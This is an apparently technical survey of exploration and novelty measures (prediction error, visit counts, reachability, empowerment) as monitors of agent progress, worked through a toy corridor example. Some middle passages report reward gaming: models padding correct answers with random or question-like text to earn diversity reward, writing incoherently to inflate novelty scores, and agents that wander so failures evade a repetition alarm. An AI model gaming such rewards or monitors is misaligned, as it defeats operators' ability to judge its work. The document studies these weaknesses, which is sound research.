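Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with ordinary selection, which favours robots that finish closer to the goal. Their hard maze was deceptive because dead ends led towards the goal, while the real route first led away from it. Selection by distance to the goal solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39. In an easier maze, novelty search and selection by distance both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed a third as many attempts.

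The experiment is good evidence against one kind of task-specific measure, distance to the goal, which misled the search. It is weaker evidence that novelty can show whether a single run is making progress. A successful search in the hard maze tried about 35,000 robots on average, and nearly all of those robots failed. The search needs only one success and can use the failures as starting points, but a monitor has to assess each run individually.

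The result also depended on the outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could drive out into empty space and end somewhere new every time. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection by distance to the goal succeeded in 2. A file system or the open web is more like the maze with walls removed, because an agent can always produce another file or open another page.

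The performance of novelty search also depends on how outcomes are described. When the researchers described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners could have the same description, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

### The four runs

In the parcel corridor, the natural choice of outcome is the cell where a run ends. Because there are only four runs, each run's novelty is the mean distance from its final cell to those of the other three. The last column of the table gives a simple version of prediction error. It assumes an untrained predictor that has an error of 1 the first time an action is taken in a particular cell and stores the result perfectly afterwards.

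| Run | Mean distance, by end cell | Mean distance, with the parcel's final cell as a second coordinate | Total prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| B (loop) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| C (wandering) | 10 | 16.7 | 10 |
| D (stall) | 3.3 | 6.7 | 1 |

If novelty is measured by end cell alone, the successful run (A) scores no higher than the two stuck runs (B and D), because all three finish in cell 0. Including the parcel's position raises A above B and D, but C still scores highest.

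Prediction error does better because it separates the loop and the stall from the two runs that cover new ground, though it does not distinguish success from wandering. But this separation works only while the predictor is inexperienced. After a hundred successful deliveries, it would predict every step of A correctly, and A would score 0. An agent doing a routine job well does nothing new, so an operator using novelty as an alarm would have to reset the predictor's memory for each run.

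### The noisy television

Suppose a lamp in cell 0 is on or off at random at every step. The best possible prediction is one half, which gives a squared error of 1/4 each time, however long the model trains. Run A produces a total error of 10, and repeating it adds nothing. An agent that stands beside the lamp reaches 10 within 40 steps, and its total keeps growing.

Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent keeps watching random static on a screen because it can never predict the picture. In the large study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues put a television into a virtual maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room furthest from the start. One of the agent's actions changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents that combined curiosity with a reward at the goal typically learned to reach it every time, while agents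 without curiosity never found it. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

Pathak's encoder is meant to ignore noise, and it did so in a different test. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the image with static that the agent could not influence, the agent still achieved a perfect score. A television with a remote control is harder because the picture changes when the agent acts, so the encoder may keep information about it.

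Noise can also come from an ordinary environment. In the random-network study, Montezuma's Revenge sometimes randomly repeated the player's last action, so an agent near the boundary between two rooms could not predict which room it would be in after the next step. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between the two rooms, which a displacement measure would count as a loop.

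Random network distillation avoids that trap, because the target's output for each room is fixed and both rooms soon become familiar. The lamp also becomes familiar, since it has only two appearances. Static stays unfamiliar because it never looks the same twice. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) gave agents in a simple driving simulation an extra action that returned random observations. This reduced the share of states that random network distillation reached from 45.5% to 28%.

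Peter Whidden ran into the problem while training an agent to play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game for the Game Boy. The agent earned a point whenever the screen differed noticeably from those it had seen before. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that the agent would stand still and stare at gently moving water. This happened in the starting town, according to HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours*, where grass and passing characters also moved. Combinations of these small movements kept producing screens that counted as new.

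Whidden fixed this by raising the number of pixels that had to change before a screen counted as new, so that the animation alone no longer earned a reward. This works when the important changes are large, such as when the player enters a new area, but it would miss a change in a single digit, such as the number of items the player holds. Whidden also rewarded the agent for winning battles and raising its Pokémon's levels, so its later progress doesn't show that novelty alone is enough. *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), which Whidden co-wrote, reports an agent that gets as far as completing Cerulean City, the site of the second gym.

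Software agents also face the noisy-TV problem, in which random variation registers as novelty. Logs contain times, process numbers and temporary file names, so a command that fails in exactly the same way ten times can return ten different texts. A novelty monitor that reads the raw output would not detect the stall.

### Rewarding the fall in error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it for robots that learn without a set task. The reward is the amount by which the prediction error falls, not the error itself:

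learning progress = average error before learning − average error after learning.

The model's error on the lamp is 1/4 both before and after, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. The agent also gets no reward in situations the model has mastered, only in those where the model is improving. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports that cognitive scientists have suggested something similar about people, who seem to be motivated more by how fast their uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself.

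Both averages have to come from the same kind of situation. Otherwise an agent could turn from the lamp to a blank wall, and the drop in error would count as progress. Measuring progress this way takes a lot of computation, because the software has to calculate how well an earlier version of the model would have done in the present situation. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and a year later "Exploration by Random Network Distillation" still described such methods as hard to scale.

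Hou and colleagues reduce the cost with a second network. One network predicts the next observation, and ε_t is the logarithm of its mean squared error at step t. The other, g, learns from a store of recent errors how large the error was, on average, before the predictor's last update. The reward is

r_t = g(o_t, a_t) − ε_t,

where o_t is the observation and a_t the action. Keeping the old predictor and running it again would be simpler, but single comparisons fluctuate and can be negative even when the model has learned something. The paper presents the reward as rising in step with the information that the model gains. Its theorem proves less than that: under certain assumptions, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero only when the gain is zero.

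The method worked well despite noise. In a three-room maze, it reached an average of 1,348 of the 2,176 positions across one noise-free and two noisy versions, compared with 1,252 for the next best method. In the driving simulation, adding the noisy action reduced its coverage only from 76.5% to 67%. It also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed 50 million.

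An earlier remedy, which estimates how random each situation is and subtracts that from the prediction error, was less robust. A noisy television hardly affected it in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), but its coverage fell from 33% to 13% in the driving simulation of Hou and colleagues.

Resisting noise can make a method explore less when there is no noise. Without the noisy action, four of the six rival methods covered more of the driving simulation than learning progress did, and the best covered 91%. With the noisy action, learning progress covered the most, at 67%, and the runner-up covered 61%, but each method had only five runs and the results varied by more than that gap.

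Learning progress has other weaknesses as a progress signal. It rewards anything that can be learned, whether or not it matters to the task, so a predictor that is new to the corridor improves just as much during C as during A. It is also zero both when the model has nothing left to learn and when the situation is still too hard for it to learn anything. Finally, it takes time to settle. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the reward of Hou and colleagues took about 150 steps to reach zero for both random and predictable changes, which is longer than many runs by a language-model agent.

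### Novelty rewards for language-model agents

Language-model agents can use a simpler method, because their observations are often short texts that software can compare directly. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a small penalty γ whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same run, and gives no bonus for new observations. A run with L observations, of which n are distinct, loses γ(L − n) in total. The paper sets γ to 1/40 of the reward for success. If the agent in the parcel corridor observed only its cell, run A would lose 5/40 of that reward, B 9/40, D 10/40 and C nothing. C, the wandering run, again scores best on this measure alone, but A also receives the reward for success, which is eight times its penalty.

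The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also trained two agents for 100 rounds on ALFWorld that were identical except that only one had the penalty. In rooms that neither agent had seen before, the penalty cut repeated observations from 62% to 37% of steps and raised the share of runs in which the agent found the object it needed from 65% to 86%. After longer training, the agent with the penalty completed 94% of the tasks, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier method.

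On WebShop it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 67.1% for the same competing method. Less repetition probably explains little of that lead, since its rate of repeated steps was 41%, compared with 43% for another competing method that the researchers retrained.

Failed runs by the retrained competitor consisted mostly of repeated observations, while the penalised agent kept reaching new states in its failed runs until it ran out of steps. Training had made the penalised agent wander instead of loop when it failed, so an operator who used repetition as an alarm would find these failures harder to detect.

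Dupty and colleagues argue that the agent can escape the penalty only by reaching a different state, because it chooses its actions but not the text it receives. This is true in ALFWorld, where the replies come from fixed templates. But a coding agent can create a new observation by printing any new sentence to its own terminal.

Gaming has already appeared in models that write a single answer to a question. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that received one reward for correct answers to school mathematics problems and another for answers that differed from each other. It learned to give the correct answer first and then add random text. To prevent this, the researchers reduced the diversity reward for responses unlike the question, but the model switched to irrelevant text that superficially resembled the question. The behaviour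 did not occur when a second model graded the whole response.

Novelty scores that take little compute are especially easy to inflate. Several are based on how improbable the words of a text are under the model itself, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise such scores by writing incoherently. *CDE* (2025), which rewards improbable answers, therefore limits the bonus relative to the main reward and shrinks it during training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures improbability with a frozen copy of an earlier model, so that the same text gets the same score throughout training.

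Another common safeguard is to reward novelty only in correct answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this and caps the bonus. *ExTra* (2026) compares the embedding of each correct answer with those of earlier answers to the same question. It adds the bonus only after rescaling the main reward, because adding it sooner would distort the reward for correctness.

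This condition stops a model from earning novelty reward by failing in different ways. It would not have stopped the random text in the mathematics experiment, since those answers were correct. It also requires someone to know the right answer, so the combined reward is no longer a general progress signal.

A subtler way to look new is to reword an old solution. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) tested its novelty measure by having a language model reword 300 solutions to competition mathematics problems without changing the reasoning. The reworded solutions had an average similarity of 0.834 to the originals, compared with 0.681 for different solutions to the same problem. If novelty is 1 minus similarity, rewording scores 0.166 and a different solution scores 0.319, so a model could get about half the novelty of a different solution without a new idea, although the paper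 concludes that rewording moves a solution only marginally. The rewordings were also not optimised for distance from the originals, so a model trained on the reward might find wordings that score higher.

A novelty signal can also be useful without being a reward. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up outside information when it is uncertain in an app it has not used before, and stores what it finds for later. A wrong signal leads only to an unnecessary search or a missed one.

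## State visitation: coverage, entropy and return visits

State visitation measures use counts of how often the agent reached each state instead of a predictor. Using these counts to detect progress assumes that an advancing agent reaches many states and seldom returns to old ones, while a stuck agent keeps revisiting a few.

### From a tally to a number

Let N(s) be the number of visits to state s in a run of n steps, counting the start as a visit, so that the counts sum to n + 1. The simplest summary is coverage, which is the number U of distinct states visited, or U as a share of all states if the total is known. Steps per distinct state, n/U, measures how much the agent retraces its path. The revisit rate is the share of steps that lead to a state already visited in the run. Every other step adds one new state, so the revisit rate is (n − U + 1)/n. For runs of equal length, any one of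 these three measures determines the other two.

Entropy also reflects how evenly the agent spreads its visits. If p(s) = N(s)/(n + 1) is the share of visits that went to s, then

H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

summed over the visited states. H is 0 bits if the agent never leaves one state, and reaches its maximum of log₂ U if it visits U states equally often.

| Run | Distinct cells | Steps per distinct cell | Revisit rate | Entropy by position | Distinct states with the parcel included | Entropy with the parcel included |
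|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 6 | 1.7 | 50% | 2.55 bits | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| B (loop) | 2 | 5 | 90% | 0.99 bits | 2 | 0.99 bits |
| C (wandering) | 11 | 0.9 | 0% | 3.46 bits | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| D (stall) | 1 | 10 | 100% | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

When states are defined by position alone, the successful run, A, scores well above the loop and the stall, a separation that displacement efficiency over the whole run could not provide. But C still scores highest. If the state also includes whether the agent has the parcel, A and C tie. No other formula based on visit counts can break the tie, because each run visits eleven states exactly once and the runs differ only in which states they visit.

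Evenness, H divided by log₂ U, is not enough on its own to detect a loop. It is 0.99 for both A and B, since B divides its time almost equally between two cells.

Like displacement efficiency, coverage needs a random baseline. An agent that steps left or right at random on an open line reaches 5.2 distinct cells on average in ten steps, hardly fewer than A's 6. Its coverage grows only in proportion to √n, reaching about 16 cells after 100 steps, so a fixed limit on n/U would have the same bias against long runs. On a three-dimensional grid, by contrast, about two thirds of the steps in a long random walk reach a point for the first time, so high coverage there is little evidence of purpose.

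*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das et al., 2026) measured steps per distinct location for language-model agents navigating a simplified New York while other agents tried to lure them past billboards. Over ten rounds of training, the share of agents that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. Steps per distinct location stayed fairly stable, so a monitor that used only that measure would have missed the improvement.

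### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

Learning agents usually receive visit counts in the form of a reward,

b(s) = β / √N(s),

where β sets the scale. The square root comes from statistics: the uncertainty of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus follows how much the agent still has to learn about a state.

With β = 1, the total bonus over ten steps is 10 for run C, 8.5 for A, 5.9 for B and 4.3 for D. The stalled agent in D still gets 43% as much as the wanderer in C, because the bonus falls so slowly that the hundredth visit to a state brings a tenth as much as the first. A monitor would do better to use the latest bonus than the total. At step 10, the latest bonus is 1 for C, 0.71 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.30 for D.

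In ordinary training, visit counts accumulate over many runs, as *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) points out, so an agent that pushes against the same wall in every run soon earns almost no exploration bonus. The paper instead adapts the idea to the variety of states within a single chain of reasoning by a language model. A monitor also has to reset its counts at the start of each run, just as a novelty alarm has to reset its predictor.

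### Counting when states hardly ever repeat

Raw counts are useless in a large space, where nearly every state is one the agent has never been in before. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts, which come from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible observation and updates it with experience. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on one more occurrence of it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ earlier visits among n̂ observations, these would be

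ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For a state seen twice in ten observations, ρ is 2/10 and ρ′ is 3/11, and the formula returns exactly 2. The method becomes useful when the model generalises. If a new screen resembles many earlier ones, the model already assigns it a fairly high probability, and one more example barely changes that probability, so the screen's pseudo-count is high.

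Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The values were only a fraction of the true counts, so they are better for comparing states than for counting visits. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, whereas most earlier agents had hardly scored.

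Hashing is simpler. *#Exploration* (2016) multiplies a numerical description of the state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the k results. Similar states tend to produce the same pattern of signs, so the software counts patterns instead of states. There are up to 2^k patterns, so a larger k distinguishes states more finely. *CDE* does this with the hidden states of a language model and gives an answer a larger reward if few earlier answers produced the same pattern. *Count Counts* (2025) describes density models as slow and compute-intensive for language models, and instead trains a network to estimate the visit count directly.

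Nearest-neighbour methods estimate entropy without forming groups at all. For N visited states x_1, …, x_N, the estimate rises with

(1/N) Σ log ‖x_i − x_i^(k)‖,

where x_i^(k) is the k-th closest of the other states to x_i. Widely scattered visits are far from their neighbours, which makes the average large. In a complete stall the distances are zero and the logarithm is undefined, so software has to add a constant. The distances also depend on the representation. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) computes them from the output of a fixed random network, which saves the cost of training an encoder and keeps the scale the same throughout.

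### New only if it takes many steps to reach

All these methods can treat a state as new even if the agent reached it with one easy action. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) counts an observation as new only if the agent would need more than k steps to reach it from anything in its memory.

1. A network learns from pairs of observations in the agent's own record. Pairs at most k steps apart are examples of "close", and pairs much further apart are examples of "far".
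2. During a run, the network rates how close the current observation is to each one in memory, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. C is the 90th percentile of these ratings, which is less sensitive to the network's mistakes than the highest rating. The bonus is b = α(β − C), where α sets the scale and β the level at which the bonus turns negative.
4. An observation enters the memory only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. Without this condition, the previous observation would always be in memory and nothing could ever be far away. The memory starts empty in every run.

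With k = 2 and exact distances in the parcel corridor, run C reaches three new cells after the start (3, 6 and 9), A reaches one (3), and B and D reach none. B would earn no bonus however long it continued, whereas the count bonus never quite reaches zero. If the state includes the parcel, A again matches C's total, because getting from cell 3 without the parcel to cell 4 with it takes three steps.

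Savinov and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated mazes. In the version with the most distant goals, an agent with the reachability bonus scored 24.7 points, one with Pathak's prediction-error bonus scored 11.2, and one with no bonus scored 8.6. They then removed the goals and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The reachability agent scored 475, the agent with no bonus 191, and the prediction-error agent 72. The prediction-error agent had learned to fire its gun repeatedly, a form of the noisy-television problem. Firing changes the picture, but the new picture is only one step away from the previous one, so firing earned no reachability bonus.

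For comparison, the researchers also rewarded an agent directly for each new square of floor, using its true coordinates. This agent covered the most ground, scoring 796. Reachability therefore approximates coverage for agents that have only a camera image, and like coverage, it does not measure whether exploring a place serves a purpose. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) gives the example of an empty blind alley. The far end is many steps from anything in memory, so the agent earns a bonus for walking there, even though it could have predicted from the entrance that there was nothing to find.

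### Even coverage as a goal in itself

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could learn before it has any reward. Their algorithm maximizes the entropy of the agent's state visits by building up a mixture of policies (rules for choosing actions).

1. Run the current mixture and estimate the share of time d(s) that it spends in each state.
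2. Give every state a reward that is larger the less often the mixture visits it. For entropy this is −log d(s), apart from a constant.
3. Train a new policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.
4. Add the policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat.

The paper proves that the mixture's entropy comes within any chosen margin of the maximum if the estimates and training in each round are accurate enough. In experiments on two standard control problems and a simulated four-legged robot, entropy rose steadily and the agents eventually reached states that a random agent rarely reached. These experiments measured only coverage, so they don't show that covering states evenly helps with any later task.

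The robot also shows how quickly counting visits becomes impractical. Its state has 29 dimensions, which the researchers reduced to seven and divided into 15 or 16 intervals each, making about 194 million cells. They estimated the visit distribution in each round from 100,000 steps, which could reach at most 0.05% of the cells.

A mixture of policies can have high visitation entropy across runs even if each run has very little, because the agent draws one policy at the start of a run and keeps it to the end. Suppose an agent walks to a randomly chosen cell in a corridor and stands there for the next thousand steps. Over many runs its visits would be spread almost evenly across the corridor, yet it would stall in every run. An operator who wants to detect stuck agents has to compute entropy for each run separately.

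### Go-Explore and the choice of cells

A count bonus can fade before the agent has finished exploring a promising area, and the agent may then forget how to return. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduces Go-Explore, which avoids this by keeping an archive of the states it has visited. The method groups similar states into cells and stores the best known route to each. It picks a cell, returns to it by restoring a saved simulator state, and takes random actions from there (100 in Atari games). It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces a stored route when it finds a better one. A second phase trains an agent on the best routes so that it can play when the game is less predictable.

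In the version with no knowledge of the game, a cell is a shrunken greyscale copy of the screen. The software sets the image size and number of grey levels by maximising

H_n(p) / √(|n/T − 1| + 1),

where n is the number of cells that a sample of recent frames would occupy, T is a target number, and H_n(p) is the entropy of the frames' distribution over cells divided by log n. With one cell for every frame, the archive would become unmanageable, and with one cell for everything, nothing would ever be new.

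This version averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. Defining cells by the room, the player's coordinates, the level and the keys in hand raised the average to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Part of that gain came from using the same knowledge to decide which cells to return to. The game Pitfall shows the effect of the cell definition more clearly, because using the knowledge to choose return cells made little difference there. Defining cells by room and coordinates raised the Pitfall score from 6,954 to 102,571.

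The choice of representation therefore brings task knowledge back in. Entropy and coverage have no term for the goal, but someone included keys in the state description because keys open the doors. In a simulated robot task, Ecoffet and colleagues made the goal itself, "the object is in the target shelf", part of the cell. In the corridor, run A's count likewise rises from 6 states to 11 only because a person knew that carrying the parcel mattered.

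Adding the wrong variable to the state can make coverage and entropy useless for telling runs apart. If the corridor's state includes a clock, all four runs reach eleven distinct states and 3.46 bits, including the run in which the agent pushes against a wall. The games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives agents no instructions, have such a clock in the form of a status bar that counts down the remaining steps. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) had to mask this bar so that their program could recognise states it had already visited. The benchmark's own report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), maps the states of each game to check its structure, and its map of one level contains the same pattern three times because the player has three lives.

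Leaving out a variable causes the opposite error. In *ScreenSearch*, Solodko and Wagle (2026) opened the same Notepad document with different words on the clipboard. The screens looked identical, but pasting led to different results. A count based on the screen would record copying a new word as a return to an old state, even if the task required that copy.

### Maps of games, desktops and websites

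Rudakov and colleagues built a program that explores games through coverage, without any learning. It reduces each screen to a short code and records which actions it has tried there. It then takes an untried action or follows the shortest known route to a state that has one. Among untried actions, it favors those on the parts of the image most likely to be buttons. With 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 19 of 52 levels, compared with 9 for random play. In eight-hour runs, it solved a median of 30 levels.

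Some of these solutions took many steps (a median of 69,000 for one level), and the program failed where there were too many states to search. It also got into a loop during the official evaluation. A bug left actions that restarted the game marked as untried, so the program could keep repeating the same one. A monitor using the program's tally would also have counted those actions as untried.

Solodko and Wagle at Microsoft built a shared map of 11 desktop applications, containing 31,146 states, from 1,007,406 screenshots. Two screens count as the same state if their controls and text overlap by at least 93%, after allowing for small shifts in position. In LibreOffice Math, a formula editor, this rule merged 5,453 different screens into 558 states. Without it, the agents would appear to have visited almost ten times as many states in that program.

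Solodko and Wagle compared two ways of choosing actions, taking 50 actions from each of 150 starting points. The first used the shared tally to favour actions that few agents had tried from the current screen, and the second always took the action that looked most plausible. The tally raised the average number of new states from 0.10 to 1.57, but the revisit rate was still 97%, compared with almost 100% without it, partly because the map already contained much of what lay near the starting points. An alarm set at a 90% revisit rate would have flagged both methods. When only exactly matching screens counted as the same state, agents using the tally found an average of 2.10 new states, but Solodko and Wagle do not interpret this as better coverage because the definition of a state had changed.

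The system can also reward empty activity, because it gives a bonus for each new transition as well as each new state. Typing "hello" and typing "world" are different actions, so an agent can earn the bonus just by typing new text. Solodko and Wagle also use the record of visits to filter the data they train other models on, removing stretches dominated by short loops or by actions with almost no effect.

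On the web, a page's address can serve as the state. *Go-Browse* (2025) maps a website by its addresses and keeps a list of pages still to explore, so that the agent collecting training data covers the whole site. But different states can share an address. A shopping basket, for example, may have the same address whether it is empty or full. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) therefore combines the address with what the agent observes on the page, and marks each state as unexplored, partially explored or fully explored.

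Calculating coverage as a percentage requires knowing the total number of states, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. *StateCraft* (2026), which trains video models of computer use, could calculate it because its software had generated the file systems that the agents explored. In sessions of twenty runs with 300 actions each, the agents opened 9.6% of all folders, including 63% of those at the top level but only about 1% of those seven levels down. The training data contained 5,615 distinct states with a pooled entropy of 6.70 bits, the same as for about 104 equally visited states, so a small share of the states accounted for most of the visits.

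Where the total is unknown, *StateCraft* estimates it with Chao1, a formula from ecology for the number of species that a survey missed:

Ŝ = S_obs + f₁² / (2f₂).

In the Chao1 estimator, S_obs is the number of states seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Many states seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. The estimate can fail badly for a single agent on a deliberate route. Run A visits one cell once and five cells twice, so its estimate is 6.1 cells, although the corridor has eleven.

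*Look Before You Leap* (2026) avoids the problem by listing beforehand the facts about an environment that a competent explorer should discover, such as locations and usable objects, and measuring the share that the agent finds. The measure covers only what someone considered worth finding, and every environment needs a new list.

*WebCraftBench* (2026) uses code coverage to detect when an agent has stalled. The agent tests web applications by using them, and the harness records which parts of the application's code have run. If three interactions in a row run no new code, a second language model reads the code that has not run and suggests what to try next. Coverage suits this purpose unusually well because reaching untested code is a large part of the task.

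### Wandering and necessary repetition

The alarm can be wrong even here, because the testing agent's instructions also include trying boundary conditions, such as an empty name or a very large number in a form. Three such attempts may run the same code and still expose a fault. A false alarm does little harm in this system because the agent only receives a suggestion, but stopping the run would lose the test.

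Many useful jobs consist of returning to the same states. A robot that patrols five rooms all night never covers more than five rooms, so its number of steps per distinct room keeps growing however well it works. A programmer runs the same tests after every change, and if the state is the test report, ten careful attempts to fix a difficult bug can look like ten visits to one state. Including the edited files in the state would separate the attempts, but it would also make every pointless edit look like a new state.

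Rewarding coverage can draw an agent away from such work. In one task used by Savinov and colleagues, the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The agent with the extra reward for new squares of floor scored 8.97, while an agent with no bonus scored 9.41. The agent with the bonus sometimes ran around excessively and missed objects. The loss was small, probably because the task itself gave frequent rewards. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related problem in environments that keep running after the agent completes the task, and reduces the weight of later entropy rewards to prevent too much exploration.

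An agent can also improve by exploring less. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse and treat it as a fault, since the model had settled on a narrow set of solutions. The trained model is still the better choice for an operator who can make only one attempt, though not for one who can run eight and keep the best.

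## Empowerment: how much the agent's actions can still change

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could change what it later observes, whereas visit counts record where it has already been. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 as a motive for robots and simulated organisms that have no set task. Using it to detect progress assumes that a capable agent reaches positions where it has real choices, and that a stuck agent can influence very little.

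### From mutual information to capacity

Mutual information is the number of bits that one quantity reveals, on average, about another. For an action A and a later observation S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the entropy of the observation, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. If the lamp always obeys, the action reveals 1 bit about it. If the lamp obeys nine times in ten, the action reveals 0.53 bits, and if the lamp flickers at random, it reveals nothing. A flickering lamp therefore adds nothing to empowerment, although it produces prediction errors forever.

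Mutual information depends on how often the agent chooses each action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, where 99 lead to one state and the hundredth leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the outcome is nearly always the same and the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, even though the agent can bring about either state whenever it likes. If it took the hundredth action half the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit.

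Empowerment therefore uses channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any set of action probabilities can produce:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all choices of p(a),

where s is the present state and S′ the later observation. The term comes from communications engineering, where capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy line can reliably carry information. Here the line runs from the agent's actions through its surroundings to its sensors, so an effect that the agent cannot sense does not count.

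To look n steps ahead, the calculation treats every sequence of n actions as a single action. Using capacity instead of assuming uniform choice matters more as the horizon grows. Jung and colleagues describe a state from which two different outcomes are always possible, but most long sequences end in a trap. With a five-step horizon, uniform choice gives an effective number of outcomes of only 1.14, while capacity gives 2.

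Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that, in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach within the horizon, so computing it requires no optimisation.

### The calculation and its cost

When actions have uncertain results, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
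2. For each sequence a, calculate how much its results differ from the overall mixture of results: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) ln [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)].
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate d(a) and its average, which is the current estimate of capacity. Return to step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with 100 actions, d is 0.01 for each of the 99 equivalent actions and 4.6 for the last one. Since e^4.6 is about 100, the last action's weight rises from 0.01 to 1, and the weights of the other 99 also add up to 1. After rescaling, each outcome has a probability of one half, so one round is enough to find the answer. With noise, it usually takes more rounds.

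The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. With three actions, there are 9 sequences of two steps but 59,049 of ten steps, or about 3.5 billion pairs. Their experiments typically looked three or five steps ahead.

In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) considered the algorithm too slow to use while a robot is operating. They modelled the surroundings with a neural network that predicts a bell curve over next states, and avoided sampling by passing a whole distribution of actions through the network at once. They tested the method only on a simulated pendulum, where empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still.

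All these calculations depend on what would happen after actions the agent did not take. The record of run D in the parcel corridor contains only pushes to the left in cell 0, so it does not show that the agent could have gone right. Displacement and visit counts require only the record of the run, but empowerment also requires a model of the surroundings, which someone must supply or a program must learn from other experience.

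### The parcel corridor

Here the state includes the agent's cell and whether it has the parcel, and the horizon is two steps. From most of the corridor, the agent can reach any of five cells in two steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. All four runs end at a wall, where the agent can reach only three cells and its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

| Run | Two-step empowerment, averaged over the run | Two-step empowerment at the end | Ten-step empowerment at the end |
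|---|---|---|---|
| A (success) | 2.15 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.46 bits |
| B (loop) | 1.77 bits | 1.58 bits | 4 bits |
| C (wandering) | 2.15 bits | 1.58 bits | 3.46 bits |
| D (stall) | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 4 bits |

The average separates the two stuck runs from the two that move through the corridor. It can't separate A from C, because the corridor is symmetrical around the parcel and the two runs have the same empowerment at every step.

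Empowerment is highest in cell 4, just before the agent reaches the parcel. Two steps from there, the agent could be in cell 2, 3 or 4 without the parcel, or in cell 4, 5 or 6 with it, so there are six possible states and empowerment is 2.58 bits. After the agent takes one step and picks up the parcel, empowerment falls to 2.32 bits. It falls even though the agent has made progress, because the agent can't put the parcel down and so can no longer reach any state without it.

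A longer horizon makes this worse. With ten steps, an agent that has not yet picked up the parcel can reach sixteen states, five without the parcel and eleven with it, so its empowerment is 4 bits. Once it picks up the parcel, it can reach only the eleven, and its empowerment falls to 3.46 bits. The looping and stalled runs then score higher than the successful one, because their agents can still reach states both with and without the parcel.

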